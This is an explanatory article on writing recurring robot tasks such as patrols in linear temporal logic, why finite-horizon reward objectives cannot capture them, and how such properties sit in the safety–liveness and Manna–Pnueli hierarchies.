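# Infinite-horizon specifications: repeated monitoring tasks, linear temporal logic and the limits of finite-horizon objectives

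## What a recurring task is, and the terms for stating it

A recurring task is a job that an agent has to keep doing and never finishes, such as patrolling a building, checking a sensor or returning to a charger. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example from the robotics literature, in which a robot patrols a site and measures valve levers and dial gauges at four checkpoints to find out whether some machines need shutting down. A parcel delivery, by contrast, has succeeded once the parcel reaches the right door, whatever the courier does next. A patrol has no step after which success is assured. If the robot completes a thousand perfect rounds and then parks for good, it has failed, because the task was to keep checking.

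This makes recurring tasks awkward to specify for a machine. Engineers usually give a planning or learning program its goal as a numerical score, and the common scores either cover a fixed number of steps or give early steps more weight than late ones. An alternative is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must hold over time along an endless sequence of events. Comparing the two requires terms from robotics, program verification and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

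Roboticists already distinguish tasks that finish from tasks that continue when they specify missions. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from papers published in four major robotics venues between 2013 and 2017, and derived 22 patterns from them. The patterns for plain movement are grouped into coverage, where the robot has to reach a set of locations, and surveillance, where it has to keep reaching them. A robot that visits rooms 1, 2 and 3 once and then moves between rooms 1 and 3 forever has covered all three rooms, but it is not patrolling them because it never returns to room 2.

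Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between episodic and continuing tasks. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) counts running a maze and playing tic-tac-toe as episodic, because the interaction ends naturally and starts again. In a continuing task, such as process control or autonomous monitoring, the interaction goes on without resets. The two distinctions don't always match, because "episodic" and "continuing" describe how the agent gets its experience, whereas a patrol is recurring because of what the task requires. Engineers can train a robot for an endless patrol in short episodes, and according to Kazemi and colleagues, most earlier work on learning from LTL-style requirements used episodes.

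### Two missions from robotics

Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, gave a recurring mission to a miniature car on a taped-out road network with five parking lots. The car gathers data at three of the lots and uploads it at the other two. It has to keep visiting all three gathering lots, because each supplies a different kind of data. After each gathering it has to upload at either upload lot before it gathers again, and it may not upload again until it has gathered new data. The road rules also require it to keep to the right-hand lane and make no U-turns at intersections.

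*Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) describes the second mission and runs it in simulation. A robot moves among ten locations. It does some work at one of them, the job location, and reports on that work at another, the base. It must visit both infinitely often and do at least one job between any two visits to the base. Without the last condition, the robot could return to the base several times in a row with nothing to report.

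Neither mission has a last upload or a last report. Both also have ordering rules, which a robot can break at a definite moment, for instance by gathering twice without uploading in between.

### Runs, policies and labels

The usual model of an agent in an uncertain environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that affects what can happen next has to be part of the state. For example, if a robot's motor wears out with use, the state has to include the wear.

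A run is the endless sequence of states and actions that the agent and its environment produce:

$$s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \ldots$$

A prefix is the first so many steps of a run. No robot runs for ever, so the endless run is a simplification for a system with no planned last step. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, openly adopt this simplification for what they call reactive systems, which are programs such as operating systems and plant controllers whose main role is to keep interacting with their surroundings rather than to produce a final result. If such a program stops, Manna and Pnueli extend its run by repeating a state or a dummy event for ever. On the same convention, a robot that breaks down still has an endless run.

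A policy is a rule that chooses actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, but recurring tasks often need policies that also use the history. For example, in one strategy that Svoreňová and colleagues compute for the base-and-job mission, the robot takes different actions in the same location depending on whether it has done a job since it last visited the base.

The states of a model are often little more than numbered positions, so something has to connect them with the task. Labels do this. A labelling function assigns to each state the set of basic statements, or atomic propositions, that are true there. Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a model of four states. One carries the label "gather", one carries "upload", one carries both "upload" and "recharge", and the starting state carries no label at all. As the robot moves about, its run yields an endless sequence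 of such sets:

nothing, {gather}, {upload}, nothing, {gather}, {upload, recharge}, nothing, ...

An LTL formula is true or false of this sequence of labels, so two runs with the same sequence satisfy the same formulas, even if they differ in other ways.

### Three formulas for reward

A reward is a number that the agent receives at a step, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. An objective assigns a score to a whole run. Because runs usually depend on chance, the goal is to maximise the expected score. This is the average score over all the runs that a policy $\pi$ might produce, weighted by their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes that average.

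The horizon of an objective is the number of steps that can affect the score. A finite-horizon objective depends only on the first $H$ steps, for some $H$ fixed in advance, and in its most common form it is a plain sum:

$$J_H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

Svoreňová and colleagues use a sum of this kind to add up the robot's costs over the first $n$ stages of its run. The sum excludes everything after step $H$, good or bad.

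Letting $H$ go to infinity in the plain sum does not work well for endless tasks. A robot that earns 1 every second step and a robot that earns 1 every tenth step both end up with an infinite total, and the comparison between them is lost. Discounting avoids this by shrinking later rewards. For a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1,

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

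With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the total, and the same reward at step 50 adds about 0.005. Even an agent that earns 1 at every step for ever has a total of only 9. Every step counts for something, but the distant ones count for very little. (Papers differ over whether the first reward gets the factor $\gamma$ or the factor 1. The choice multiplies every policy's total by the same constant, so it has no effect on which policy is best.)

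Limit-average reward is the long-run mean reward per step. Kazemi and colleagues define it as

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right]$$

The definition uses the "lim inf" because a running average need not converge. Suppose an agent earns 0 at step 1, 1 at each of the next two steps, 0 at each of the next four, 1 at each of the next eight, and so on in blocks that double in length. Its average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, and the lim inf is the lower limit of that swing, one third. The choice of lim inf matters little for optimal policies in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards because, as Kazemi and colleagues note, there are always optimal policies whose average converges and whose actions depend only on the current state.

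### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula adds nothing up. It divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The building blocks are the labels, the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not", and four operators about time:

- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

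Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write two standard reinforcement learning test problems in LTL. Balancing a pole on a moving cart becomes G up, and driving a car to its destination becomes F goal. An example of "until" is the formula "still U charged" for a robot on its charger. It requires the robot to stand still until the battery is full and the battery to fill eventually, so a robot that stands still forever because the socket has no power violates the formula.

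Strictly speaking, X and U are enough, because F p is shorthand for "true U p" and G p is shorthand for "not F not p", meaning p never fails at any step. Operators can also apply to formulas that already contain operators, and the formula for a patrol puts G in front of F.

Formulas also have horizons. The formula "p and X p" requires p now and at the next step, so the first two steps of a run determine whether the run satisfies it. "F goal" has no such limit, because a car that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later.

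The logic came out of the study of programs that are never meant to stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical theory of program correctness covered only programs with a beginning, an end and a result to check at the end. It left out operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". Whenever an operating system receives a request, it should eventually respond, and Pnueli wrote this as G(request implies F response). Pnueli adapted the logic from the tense logics that philosophers had developed for reasoning about past and future, but kept only the future part and used only two operators, F and G. The later robotics papers also use X and U. Pnueli's examples were all about software, but the framework covered any system that changes in discrete steps, and the paper mentions robot-driving programs in passing.

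With a policy and a formula in hand, one can ask how likely the policy is to do the task. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run produced by the policy satisfies the formula:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi) = \Pr\left[\text{a run under } \pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi\right]$$

The probabilities of endless runs are defined from their finite prefixes. Under a given policy, the probability that a run begins with a particular prefix is the product of the probabilities of the prefix's transitions. For example, if two moves in a row each succeed with probability 0.9, the prefix in which both succeed has probability 0.81. Svoreňová and colleagues explain that the probabilities of all the finite prefixes determine a single consistent assignment of probabilities to sets of endless runs, and that this assignment always gives a probability to the set of runs that satisfy an LTL formula.

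Yang and colleagues treat this as another objective in the sense above. A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so the expected score is the satisfaction probability. A patrol that lapses after a thousand good rounds scores 0, the same as one that never began.

### The two-route patrol

A made-up example shows how these objectives differ. A robot has one site to watch and chooses once, at step 0, between two routes.

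| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps at which the robot visits the site | 2, 4, 6, ..., 100 | 4, 8, 12, ..., without end |
| What happens later | The robot breaks down after step 100, for good | The robot keeps going |
| Reward | 1 for each visit, 0 at every other step | 1 for each visit, 0 at every other step |

Nothing in this example is random. The robot is certain to break down on the fast route, nobody is there to repair it, and it cannot change routes along the way. Each route therefore produces exactly one run, and choosing a policy means choosing between two runs.

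The example fits into a small MDP. The slow route is a cycle of four states, with the label "site" on the fourth. The fast route needs a hundred states, even though the robot only moves back and forth, because the state has to record how close the robot is to breaking down. Every second state on this route has the label "site". The starting state and a "broken" state that the robot never leaves bring the total to 106. Following Manna and Pnueli's convention, the fast run continues after the breakdown, staying in the "broken" state forever from step 101, with no label and no reward. The three reward formulas do not all favour the same route, and only the slow run satisfies the requirement to keep visiting the site.

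## Writing patrols in linear temporal logic

In LTL, the requirement to keep visiting a site is GF site. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "F site" means a visit now or later, and the G in front requires this to be true at every step, so a run satisfies GF site if

$$\text{for every step } t \text{ there is a step } t' \geq t \text{ at which "site" is true.}$$

The formula "G F site" is true exactly when the robot visits the site infinitely often. If the robot made only finitely many visits, "F site" would be false from the step after the last one. If it makes infinitely many, another visit always lies ahead. The formula sets no limit on the gaps between visits, so a robot that visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies it.

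Each of the three runs below has a few opening steps and then a part that repeats forever. A dash means the robot is somewhere else.

| Run | F site | GF site | FG site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: –, –, then (site, –) repeated | true | true | false |
| B: site, site, site, then – for ever | true | false | false |
| C: –, site, –, then site for ever | true | true | true |

Run B is a small version of the fast route in the two-route patrol. The robot visits the site three times and never returns, so "F site" is false from the fourth step on and "GF site" fails.

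The last column reverses the order of the two operators. FG site requires that, from some step on, the robot is at the site at every step. Run A fails this because the robot keeps leaving. Any run that satisfies FG site also satisfies GF site, but not the other way round. Formulas of the form GF p express recurrence properties, and those of the form FG p express persistence properties. The negation of a recurrence property is a persistence property, so a run violates GF site exactly when it satisfies FG(not site), which means that from some step on the robot is never at the site.

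A patrol of two rooms needs GF, because FG would require the robot to settle in both rooms at once. FG suits a robot that should end up somewhere and stay. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, use it for a robot that has to reach three base stations in order and then remain at the third. FG p also allows p to switch between true and false before it stays true, as in run C. When Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students whether particular runs satisfied particular formulas, four answers wrongly treated FG p as if p had to stay true from the first time it became true.

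### Several sites, obstacles and responses

Longer formulas use the symbols ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies". A patrol of two sites, a and b, is written GF a ∧ GF b, which requires infinitely many visits to each site but sets no order. GF(a ∧ b) instead requires the robot to be at both sites at the same step, infinitely often. A single robot cannot do this if the sites are apart, but the formula makes sense for a team. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents that learn from LTL formulas, includes a task that requires the first robot to be in the blue zone while the second is in the green zone, infinitely often.

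Obstacles add a clause with G alone. Guo and Zavlanos simulated a robot in a workspace ten metres square, with a base station in each of three corners, and gave it this task:

$$\text{GF}\,b_1 \wedge \text{GF}\,b_2 \wedge \text{GF}\,b_3 \wedge \text{G}\,\neg\text{obstacle}$$

The robot has to return to every station for ever and may never touch an obstacle, not even once in a million steps.

Many patrols also require the robot to react to what it finds. The formula G(a → F b) requires that whenever a happens, b happens in the same step or a later one. Pnueli's rule that an operating system must eventually respond to each request has the same form. In their catalogue of mission patterns, Menghi and colleagues call this a delayed reaction and list two faster versions. G(a → b) requires the reaction in the same step, and G(a → X b) requires it in the next one.

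A response formula on its own can be satisfied by doing nothing. If a never happens, G(a → F b) is true, so a robot that must report after each inspection can comply by never inspecting anything. Guo and colleagues avoid this in one of their test tasks by adding a recurrence clause:

$$\text{GF blue} \wedge \text{G}(\text{blue} \to \text{F green}) \wedge \text{G}\,\neg(\text{yellow} \vee \text{magenta})$$

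The agent has to keep visiting the blue zone, eventually visit the green zone after each visit to blue, and avoid the other two zones. It can still visit blue ten times and then green once, because one visit to green meets the requirement for all the earlier visits to blue. If each visit to blue needs its own visit to green, the formula has to use "until".

### The base-and-job formula

Svoreňová and colleagues needed such a formula for their base-and-job mission, which they write as

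$$\text{GF base} \wedge \text{GF job} \wedge \text{G}\big(\text{base} \to \text{X}(\neg\text{base}\ \text{U}\ \text{job})\big)$$

The first clause requires the robot to visit the base infinitely often, and the second requires the same for the job location. In the third clause, G applies the rule inside the brackets at every step, and "base →" restricts the rule to steps when the robot is at the base. X means that, starting from the next step, the robot must stay away from the base until it reaches the job location.

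Without the X, the rule would require "not base" at the step when the robot is at the base. Because the job is somewhere else, no run that visited the base could then satisfy the rule. The "until" forbids the robot from returning to the base before it does the job, and requires it to do the job eventually. This makes the second clause redundant, because a robot that visits the base infinitely often and does a job after each visit also does infinitely many jobs. Keeping the clause makes the mission easier to read.

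Each of the following loops, repeated for ever from the start of the run, tests a different part of the formula:

- Base, corridor, job, corridor. This satisfies all three clauses.
- Base, job, job, job. This also satisfies them, because the formula does not limit the number of jobs between reports.
- Base, corridor, base, job. This violates the third clause at the second visit to the base.
- Base, base, job. This violates the third clause too, although the robot has only waited at the base for an extra step.

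The violation in the last loop is probably unintended, because the formula counts every step at the base, whereas a person would count only arrivals. Menghi and colleagues deal with the same problem in one of their patterns by applying the rule only when the robot leaves. Here, "base" on the left of the arrow would become "base ∧ X ¬base".

The same construction works for other missions. Guo and Zavlanos use it for a robot that must pick up a supply between any two visits to base stations, with "b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃" in place of "base". Smith and colleagues built a data-gathering car that needs the rule in both directions, G(gather → X(¬gather U upload)) and G(upload → X(¬upload U gather)).

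### The catalogue of patrols

To build their catalogue, Menghi and colleagues went through 306 robotics papers and labelled each mission requirement with keywords such as "patrol". They linked related keywords in a graph, merged those that named the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that described only an action, such as "balance". They then wrote a template formula for each remaining problem, drawing on formulas in the surveyed papers and on older catalogues from software engineering.

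Five of the patterns are kinds of patrolling. In the example runs, the sites are 1, 2 and 3, and location 4 is outside the patrol.

| Pattern | What the robot must do | A run that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolling | Keep visiting all the sites, in any order | 1, 2, 3, then (1, 3) repeated |
| Sequenced patrolling | Keep visiting the sites one after the other | 1, 4, 3, 1, 4, 2, then (1, 3) repeated |
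| Ordered patrolling | Also never visit a site ahead of the one before it in the order | 1, 4, 3, 1, 4, 2, then (1, 2, 3) repeated |
| Strict ordered patrolling | Also never revisit a site before visiting the next one | 1, 4, 1, 2, 4, 3, then (1, 2, 3) repeated |
| Fair patrolling | Keep visiting all the sites, with visit counts that differ by at most one | 1, 4, 3, 1, 4, 2, then (1, 2, 1, 3) repeated |

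The formula for sequenced patrolling, GF(1 ∧ F(2 ∧ F 3)), is equivalent to plain patrolling, so it does not fix the order of visits. If a robot visits all three sites infinitely often, in any order, every visit to site 1 is eventually followed by a visit to site 2 and then by a visit to site 3. A robot that repeats the cycle 3, 2, 1 forever therefore satisfies the formula. "Eventually" allows anything to happen in the meantime, so enforcing an order requires "until".

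For two sites, a and b, the template for strict ordered patrolling is

$$\text{GF}(a \wedge \text{F}\,b) \wedge (\neg b\ \text{U}\ a) \wedge \text{G}\big(b \to \text{X}(\neg b\ \text{U}\ a)\big) \wedge \text{G}\big(a \to \text{X}(\neg a\ \text{U}\ b)\big)$$

The second clause requires the robot to start with a. The third forbids it from returning to b before it visits a again, and the fourth forbids it from returning to a before it visits b. These three clauses force the robot to alternate between a and b for ever, so the first clause is redundant. Without the fourth clause, the robot could visit a several times before moving on to b, as ordered patrolling allows.

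Patrolling also appeared in three of the five test scenarios that Menghi and colleagues defined with the robotics companies Bosch and PAL Robotics. In one, a robot goes round four locations in a supermarket in a fixed order and reports products that have run out.

### Mistakes in translation

Ordering clauses are easy to get wrong when there are more than two stations. Cai, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications*, wanted a robot to visit four stations repeatedly and in sequence: Base, Survey, Report, Supply. Their formula was

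$$\begin{aligned} &\text{GF Base} \wedge \text{G}\big(\text{Base} \to \text{X}(\neg\text{Base}\ \text{U}\ \text{Survey})\big) \\ &\wedge \text{G}\big(\text{Survey} \to \text{X}(\neg\text{Survey}\ \text{U}\ \text{Report})\big) \\ &\wedge \text{G}\big(\text{Report} \to \text{X}(\neg\text{Report}\ \text{U}\ \text{Supply})\big) \end{aligned}$$

A robot that goes round in the opposite direction (Base, Supply, Report, Survey) also satisfies it. Between two visits to Base there is always a visit to Survey, between two visits to Survey there is always one to Report, and between two visits to Report there is always one to Supply. Each clause stops the robot from repeating a station too early, but none stops it from going to a wrong station first. To fix the order, the clause for Base has to rule out the other stations as well:

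$$\text{G}\big(\text{Base} \to \text{X}((\neg\text{Base} \wedge \neg\text{Report} \wedge \neg\text{Supply})\ \text{U}\ \text{Survey})\big)$$

The clauses for Survey and Report need the same change, and Supply needs a clause of its own that leads back to Base.

Part of the difficulty is that requirements written in English can be ambiguous. Two researchers who helped write the pattern catalogue independently tried to match 436 requirements from existing robot software projects to its patterns. They found that the patterns could not express 66 of the requirements, and at least one researcher considered another 102 ambiguous. Both thought the remaining 268 were clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these.

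Greenman and colleagues measured the errors people make in writing formulas by asking 57 students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before to translate short English sentences about a panel of three lights. The students got 47% of their formulas wrong and the researchers 28%. These rates probably overstate the errors in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that people had already got wrong and most participants had no tool to check what their formulas meant. The most common mistake was to leave out a G. This is serious in a patrol, because dropping the G from GF site leaves F site, which a single visit satisfies.

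### What the formulas provide

Despite these pitfalls, the formulas have several advantages over a list of waypoints. G and F refer to the whole run, so nobody has to decide in advance how many rounds the robot will make. In an example from *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a robot must survey a kitchen periodically, visit the meeting room right after each visit to the kitchen, recharge periodically, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. One of the trajectories shown with the example violates the specification because the robot briefly leaves wifi range.

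"Until" lets a formula depend on what the robot has already done. In the base-and-job mission, the robot may return to the base only after it has done a job. The engineer can write this rule without adding "job done" to the map of the building, although the planning software will have to keep track of whether the job is done.

Engineers can also write requirements separately and join them with ∧. The combined formula is true only if every clause is true, so adding a clause never weakens the others. But one impossible clause makes the whole formula impossible to satisfy. Cai and colleagues consider a robot whose survey points may turn out to be surrounded by water. They treat G ¬obstacle as a hard constraint that the robot must always obey, and the patrol as a soft one that it should follow as closely as the terrain allows.

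A formula refers to labels rather than coordinates, so the same formula can be used on different maps. In the navigation tasks of *SpecRLBench*, Guo and colleagues place the coloured zones at random at the start of each trial, and the formula stays the same. Labels can also describe things other than places. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* gives the example "There is a cup on the table", which can become true or false when a person moves the cup, even if the robot stands still.

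### Assumptions about the surroundings

Suppose that a robot has to keep visiting a room behind an automatic door that it does not control. GF room asks too much, because if the door jams for good, the robot fails through no fault of its own. An assumption–guarantee formula makes the duty conditional:

$$\text{GF open} \to \text{GF room}$$

The assumption–guarantee formula GF open → GF room requires the robot to visit the room infinitely often if the door opens infinitely often. If the door opens only finitely many times, the formula is true whatever the robot does. The response formula G(open → F room) is stricter because it requires a visit after an opening even if the door never opens again.

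Robotics researchers often use a larger version of this formula called GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1. Assumptions about the environment go on the left of the arrow, and the robot's guarantees go on the right. Both sides can include recurrence requirements and rules that must hold at every step. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022) explains that the robot's guarantees hold as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes such a task as a game between the environment, which controls what the sensors detect, and the robot, which controls its own actions. In its example, the robot may assume that a block will eventually appear, but it can only pick up a block once it senses one.

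A robot may also share its workspace with a moving agent it does not control. In *Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017), the pair must reach three combinations of positions infinitely often. The robot's plan has to work for every behaviour of the other agent that the assumptions allow.

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a robot that parks against the door and holds it shut satisfies GF open → GF room without ever entering the room. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) addresses this problem with a maze in which a robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners while a second robot, treated as a moving obstacle, is assumed to keep visiting the other two. If the first robot can trap the second, the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to patrol. The paper proposes assuming that the environment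 will satisfy its assumptions as long as the robot does not prevent it, so the first robot can no longer avoid patrolling by trapping the second.

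## Why no finite stretch of behaviour settles a recurring task

A finite record of a robot's behaviour is not enough on its own to determine whether its run satisfies GF site. For any number of steps H, any prefix of that length can be extended to a run that satisfies the formula, by keeping the robot at the site at every later step, or to one that violates it, by keeping it away from the site at every later step.

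| Steps 1 to H | Every later step | Number of visits | GF site |
|---|---|---|---|
| any prefix | site | infinitely many | true |
| the same prefix | – | at most H | false |

The two runs agree on the first H steps, so any function of those steps has the same value for both. GF site is true of one run and false of the other, so no function of the first H steps can equal its truth value, however large H is.

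Approximation does not help either. Suppose a satisfying run should score 1 and a violating run 0, but a reward function that uses only the first H steps gives both runs the score x. The errors |1 − x| and |0 − x| add up to at least 1, so the score is wrong by at least one half on at least one of the runs. Raising H from a hundred to a million does not change this worst case.

The first H steps have no effect on whether GF site is true. Deleting them removes at most H visits, so if there were infinitely many visits, infinitely many remain. A robot that never visits the site in its first year can still satisfy the formula. A finite-horizon reward depends entirely on those first H steps, so a policy that maximises it can patrol poorly.

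The proof assumes that both continuations are possible, but a particular environment may rule one of them out. An engineer who has the full MDP of the two-route patrol knows from the first move that the fast route ends in a breakdown, but an observer who has no model and sees only the robot's location gets no warning of the breakdown in the first hundred steps.

With a model, a finite argument can also prove that a robot will patrol for ever. The usual method, described by Manna and Pnueli, is to find a quantity that measures the distance to the desired event and show that it keeps falling until the event happens. On the slow route, the number of steps to the next visit goes 3, 2, 1, 0, then restarts at 3, so another visit always follows.

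### What a prefix can prove

A finite prefix can settle some other formulas. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) calls a prefix a "good prefix" if every continuation satisfies the formula, and a "bad prefix" if none does.

| Formula | Good prefixes | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ X p | p holds at the first two steps | p fails at the first or second step |
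| F p | p holds at least once | none |
| G p | none | p fails at least once |
| p U q | q occurs, and p holds at every step before it | p and q are both false at some step before q has occurred |
| GF p | none | none |
| FG p | none | none |

For an F task such as a delivery, a prefix can prove success but never failure. For a G task, a prefix can prove only failure. One collision proves that a robot has violated G ¬obstacle, but no collision-free prefix proves that it will satisfy the formula.

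A finite stretch of behaviour can prove that an "until" formula is satisfied or that it is violated. Bauer and colleagues give a C++ example in which a program should not start a new thread before it has finished initialising, written ¬spawn U init. If a thread starts first, the program has violated the rule, and if initialisation finishes first, it has satisfied the rule whatever it does afterwards. Before either happens, the behaviour so far does not settle the question. A program that never does either violates the rule without producing a bad prefix.

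Most real missions mix these cases. In the base-and-job mission, two visits to the base with no job in between form a bad prefix. The mission has no good prefixes, because the robot could always park after its latest report.

### The hierarchy of temporal properties

Manna and Pnueli arrange properties in a hierarchy by how one defines a set of infinite runs from a set of finite sequences. For a patrol, the finite sequences could be all those that end with the robot at the site. One can then require that all prefixes of a run belong to this set (G site), that at least one does (F site), that infinitely many do (GF site), or that all but finitely many do (FG site).

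Other sets of finite sequences give other properties, and each of the four requirements defines a class of properties. Manna and Pnueli add two compound classes, and Yang and colleagues list a seventh, the finitary properties, at the bottom of the hierarchy.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | the first H steps always decide, for some fixed H | p ∧ X p |
| Safety | all prefixes belong to the chosen set | G p |
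| Guarantee | at least one prefix belongs to it | F p |
| Obligation | a logical combination of safety and guarantee properties | F a ∧ G b |
| Recurrence | infinitely many prefixes belong to it | GF p |
| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes belong to it | FG p |
| Reactivity | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence properties | GF a ∧ FG b |

(Manna and Pnueli themselves use "finitary property" for a set of finite sequences, which is a different meaning.)

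Every guarantee property is also a recurrence property, because once one prefix contains a visit, all longer ones do too. F site therefore means the same as "at infinitely many steps, a visit has already happened". This is GF p if p may describe the history up to the present step, as Manna and Pnueli allow. Safety properties are recurrence properties for a similar reason, since if a robot's record so far is clean at infinitely many steps, it is clean at every step.

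The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. A finitary property is both because a fixed H gives every run a good or bad prefix by step H. For the other direction, suppose that every satisfying run has a good prefix and every violating run has a bad one. The undecided prefixes form a tree, which branches in finitely many ways at each step because there are finitely many sets of labels. If the tree contained prefixes of every length, it would also contain an endless branch, by König's lemma. That branch would be a run with no good or bad prefix, which contradicts the assumption. So the undecided prefixes have a maximum length, and H can be one more than that. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the finitary properties are also exactly those that LTL can express with "next" as the only temporal operator.

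GF site is neither a safety nor a guarantee property, because it has no good or bad prefixes. It isn't an obligation property either, because no rule for guessing whether it holds is eventually right on every run. Suppose an observer guesses "patrolling" or "lapsed" after every step, can change the guess any number of times, and succeeds if the guesses are right from some step on. For any rule the observer uses, consider a run in which the robot stays away from the site until the observer guesses "lapsed", visits once, and repeats this for ever. A successful observer must guess "lapsed" eventually after each visit, because a robot that stayed away for ever would violate GF site. The run therefore has infinitely many visits and satisfies GF site, but the observer wrongly guesses "lapsed" infinitely often.

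The same construction shows that GF site is not a persistence property. Here, a prefix passes the test when the observer guesses "patrolling". Manna and Pnueli note that a property is an obligation property exactly when it is both a recurrence property and a persistence property, so GF site is not an obligation property.

Adding sites or obstacles to a patrol keeps it in the recurrence class. GF a ∧ GF b requires infinitely many completed rounds, where a round ends at the first visit to b after a new visit to a. Manna and Pnueli generalise this idea to prove that the conjunction of two recurrence properties is always a recurrence property. Safety properties are also recurrence properties, so the clause G ¬obstacle can be added without leaving the class. The response rule G(a → F b) is a recurrence property too, because it requires infinitely many steps with no request still waiting. The assumption–guarantee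 formula GF open → GF room needs the reactivity class, because it is equivalent to FG ¬open ∨ GF room, the disjunction of a persistence property and a recurrence property. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula, as *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) recounts.

Recurrence is common in software requirements as well. The documentation of Spot, a tool for working with LTL, sorts 55 widely used specification patterns by the most precise class that fits each. Of these, 37 are safety properties and 12 are recurrence properties.

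### Safety and liveness

An older and coarser division has only two classes. Leslie Lamport proposed it informally in 1977: a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that some good thing eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its first formal definition. In terms of prefixes, the two definitions are:

- Safety: every run that violates the property has a bad prefix.
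- Liveness: no prefix is bad, so every prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property.

In *Recognizing safety and liveness* (1987), Alpern and Schneider explain that a "bad thing" has to be irremediable. A mistake that a robot can still make up for does not by itself violate the property. A long absence from the site is therefore not a bad thing in their sense, because the robot can still return.

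Every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the set of all runs that have no bad prefix for P. The liveness property is the set of all runs that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix. This set is a liveness property because any prefix that is not bad has a continuation that satisfies P, and every continuation of a bad prefix is in the set. Only the runs that satisfy P belong to both sets.

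In the base-and-job mission, the rule against two reports without a job in between belongs to the safety part. A robot that parks in the corridor on its first day and stays there never breaks this rule, so the liveness part must require it to keep working. Manna and Pnueli warn about a similar gap in software, where a specification forbids two processes from using a shared resource at once but doesn't require that each process eventually gets its turn. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets that specification.

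Liveness alone doesn't identify recurring tasks, since F site and GF site are both liveness properties, yet one visit satisfies F site. This is part of Manna and Pnueli's case for a finer classification. The negation of F site is G ¬site, a safety property that a single visit violates, whereas the negation of GF site is FG ¬site, another liveness property. So whatever a robot has done so far, it can still go on to satisfy or violate GF site.

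### Runs that are close together

Topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and limits, gives another way to see this. Manna and Pnueli define the distance between two different runs as

$$d(\sigma, \sigma') = 2^{-j}, \quad \text{where } j \text{ is the first position at which they differ,}$$

counting positions from 0. Two runs that agree for a long time are therefore close together, and a sequence of runs converges to a limit if its members agree with the limit for longer and longer.

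For every k, a robot that visits the site at each of the first k steps and then never returns violates GF site. As k grows, these runs converge to one in which the robot is always at the site, which satisfies the formula. Conversely, a robot that stays away for k steps and then stays at the site for ever satisfies GF site for every k, but these runs converge to one in which the robot never visits the site, which violates the formula.

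Safety properties are the closed sets in this topology, meaning that any limit of satisfying runs also satisfies the property. The second sequence shows that GF site is not closed. Guarantee properties are the open sets, meaning that each satisfying run has a finite prefix whose every continuation also satisfies the property. The first sequence shows that GF site is not open. Finitary properties are both open and closed.

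A recurrence property is a G-delta set, meaning a countable intersection of open sets. For GF site, these open sets are "at least one visit", "at least two visits", "at least three visits" and so on. A finite prefix can show that a run meets any one of these conditions, but no prefix can show that it meets all of them. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every run. GF site and its negation are both dense, so every run has both satisfying and violating runs arbitrarily close to it.

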